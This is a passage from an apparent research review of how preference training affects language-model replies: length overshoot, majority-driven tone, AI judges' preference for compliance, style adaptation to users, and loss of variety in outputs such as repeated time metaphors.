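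*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a similar overshoot after reinforcement learning, with replies well beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data. But whether replies became longer or shorter depended on the preference data. A reward model trained on English preferences made them much longer, while one trained on multilingual preferences made them slightly shorter.

These results don't refute the claim about divided raters, because neither dataset is known to contain two equal groups with opposite tastes in length. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, people tended to prefer the longer of two replies when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. This pattern could come from people who all like medium-length replies, or from a mix of people with different tastes.

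### Tone and caution

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that if 60% of annotators prefer direct replies and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, the model will learn the majority's preference and be direct. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its prediction is consistent with a proof in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that standard preference training over-represents the majority when two replies compete.

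Both accounts leave out replies between the extremes. A reply with one short caveat may be less irritating than a long warning to people who want directness, and still reassure people who want caution. If each group ranks it second, comparisons can favour it for the same reason they can favour 100 words.

AI judges' preferences aren't a simple midpoint either. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* favoured replies that offered the user more. On requests where human raters disagreed about refusing, it preferred the reply that complied in 68% of comparisons and the refusal in 18%. When both replies refused, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that simply said it couldn't comply lost 71% of the time.

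An assistant can also adapt its style to the user, but it may do so crudely. Sadi and colleagues put 50 medical questions to their five models, with and without a sentence about who was asking. Answers were about 45% longer when the user gave an identity, whether patient, physician or researcher. In a separate set of safety-related questions, claiming expertise did not reduce the models' safety caveats. The models treated physicians and patients much alike, though the two groups may well want different amounts of detail and warning.

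### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make an assistant's replies more alike, which is different from averaging. Suppose again that half the users want 50 words and half want 200. A model that always writes 50 words has lost variety, but its replies still suit half the users. A model that always writes 125 words has averaged the two preferences. One that writes 50 words half the time and 200 the other half has done neither, yet its mean length is also 125. The mean alone can't distinguish the last two models, so researchers need to look at the distribution of lengths.

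*Artificial Hivemind* argues that language models repeat themselves and resemble one another. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time. The paper reports two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and a language model labelled what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, while a weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 replies that the original researchers supplied, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%.

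On either account, the models mostly return one familiar metaphor. A river is not halfway between other comparisons, so the models are repeating a mode rather than averaging. The reanalysis also found 132 replies that offered several metaphors, which is similar to answering several readings of an ambiguous request at once. Nearly all of these replies came from five of the 15 models.

How similar assistants' replies seem depends on the comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* treats two replies as very similar if their embeddings score above 0.8 on a standard similarity measure. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies to the same prompt exceeded this threshold even when they expressed different ideas. Same-prompt replies in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither study collected human replies to the same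 prompts. Comparing finished assistants also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of similar training data.

Loss of variety can hide the ambiguity in a request. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had language models write ten programs for each incomplete coding task. On average, these programs disagreed 2.79 times as much as programs written for the original, complete tasks. But for many of the incomplete tasks, all ten programs followed the same interpretation. A developer who relied on disagreement between samples to detect ambiguity would miss these tasks, even when the shared interpretation was wrong.
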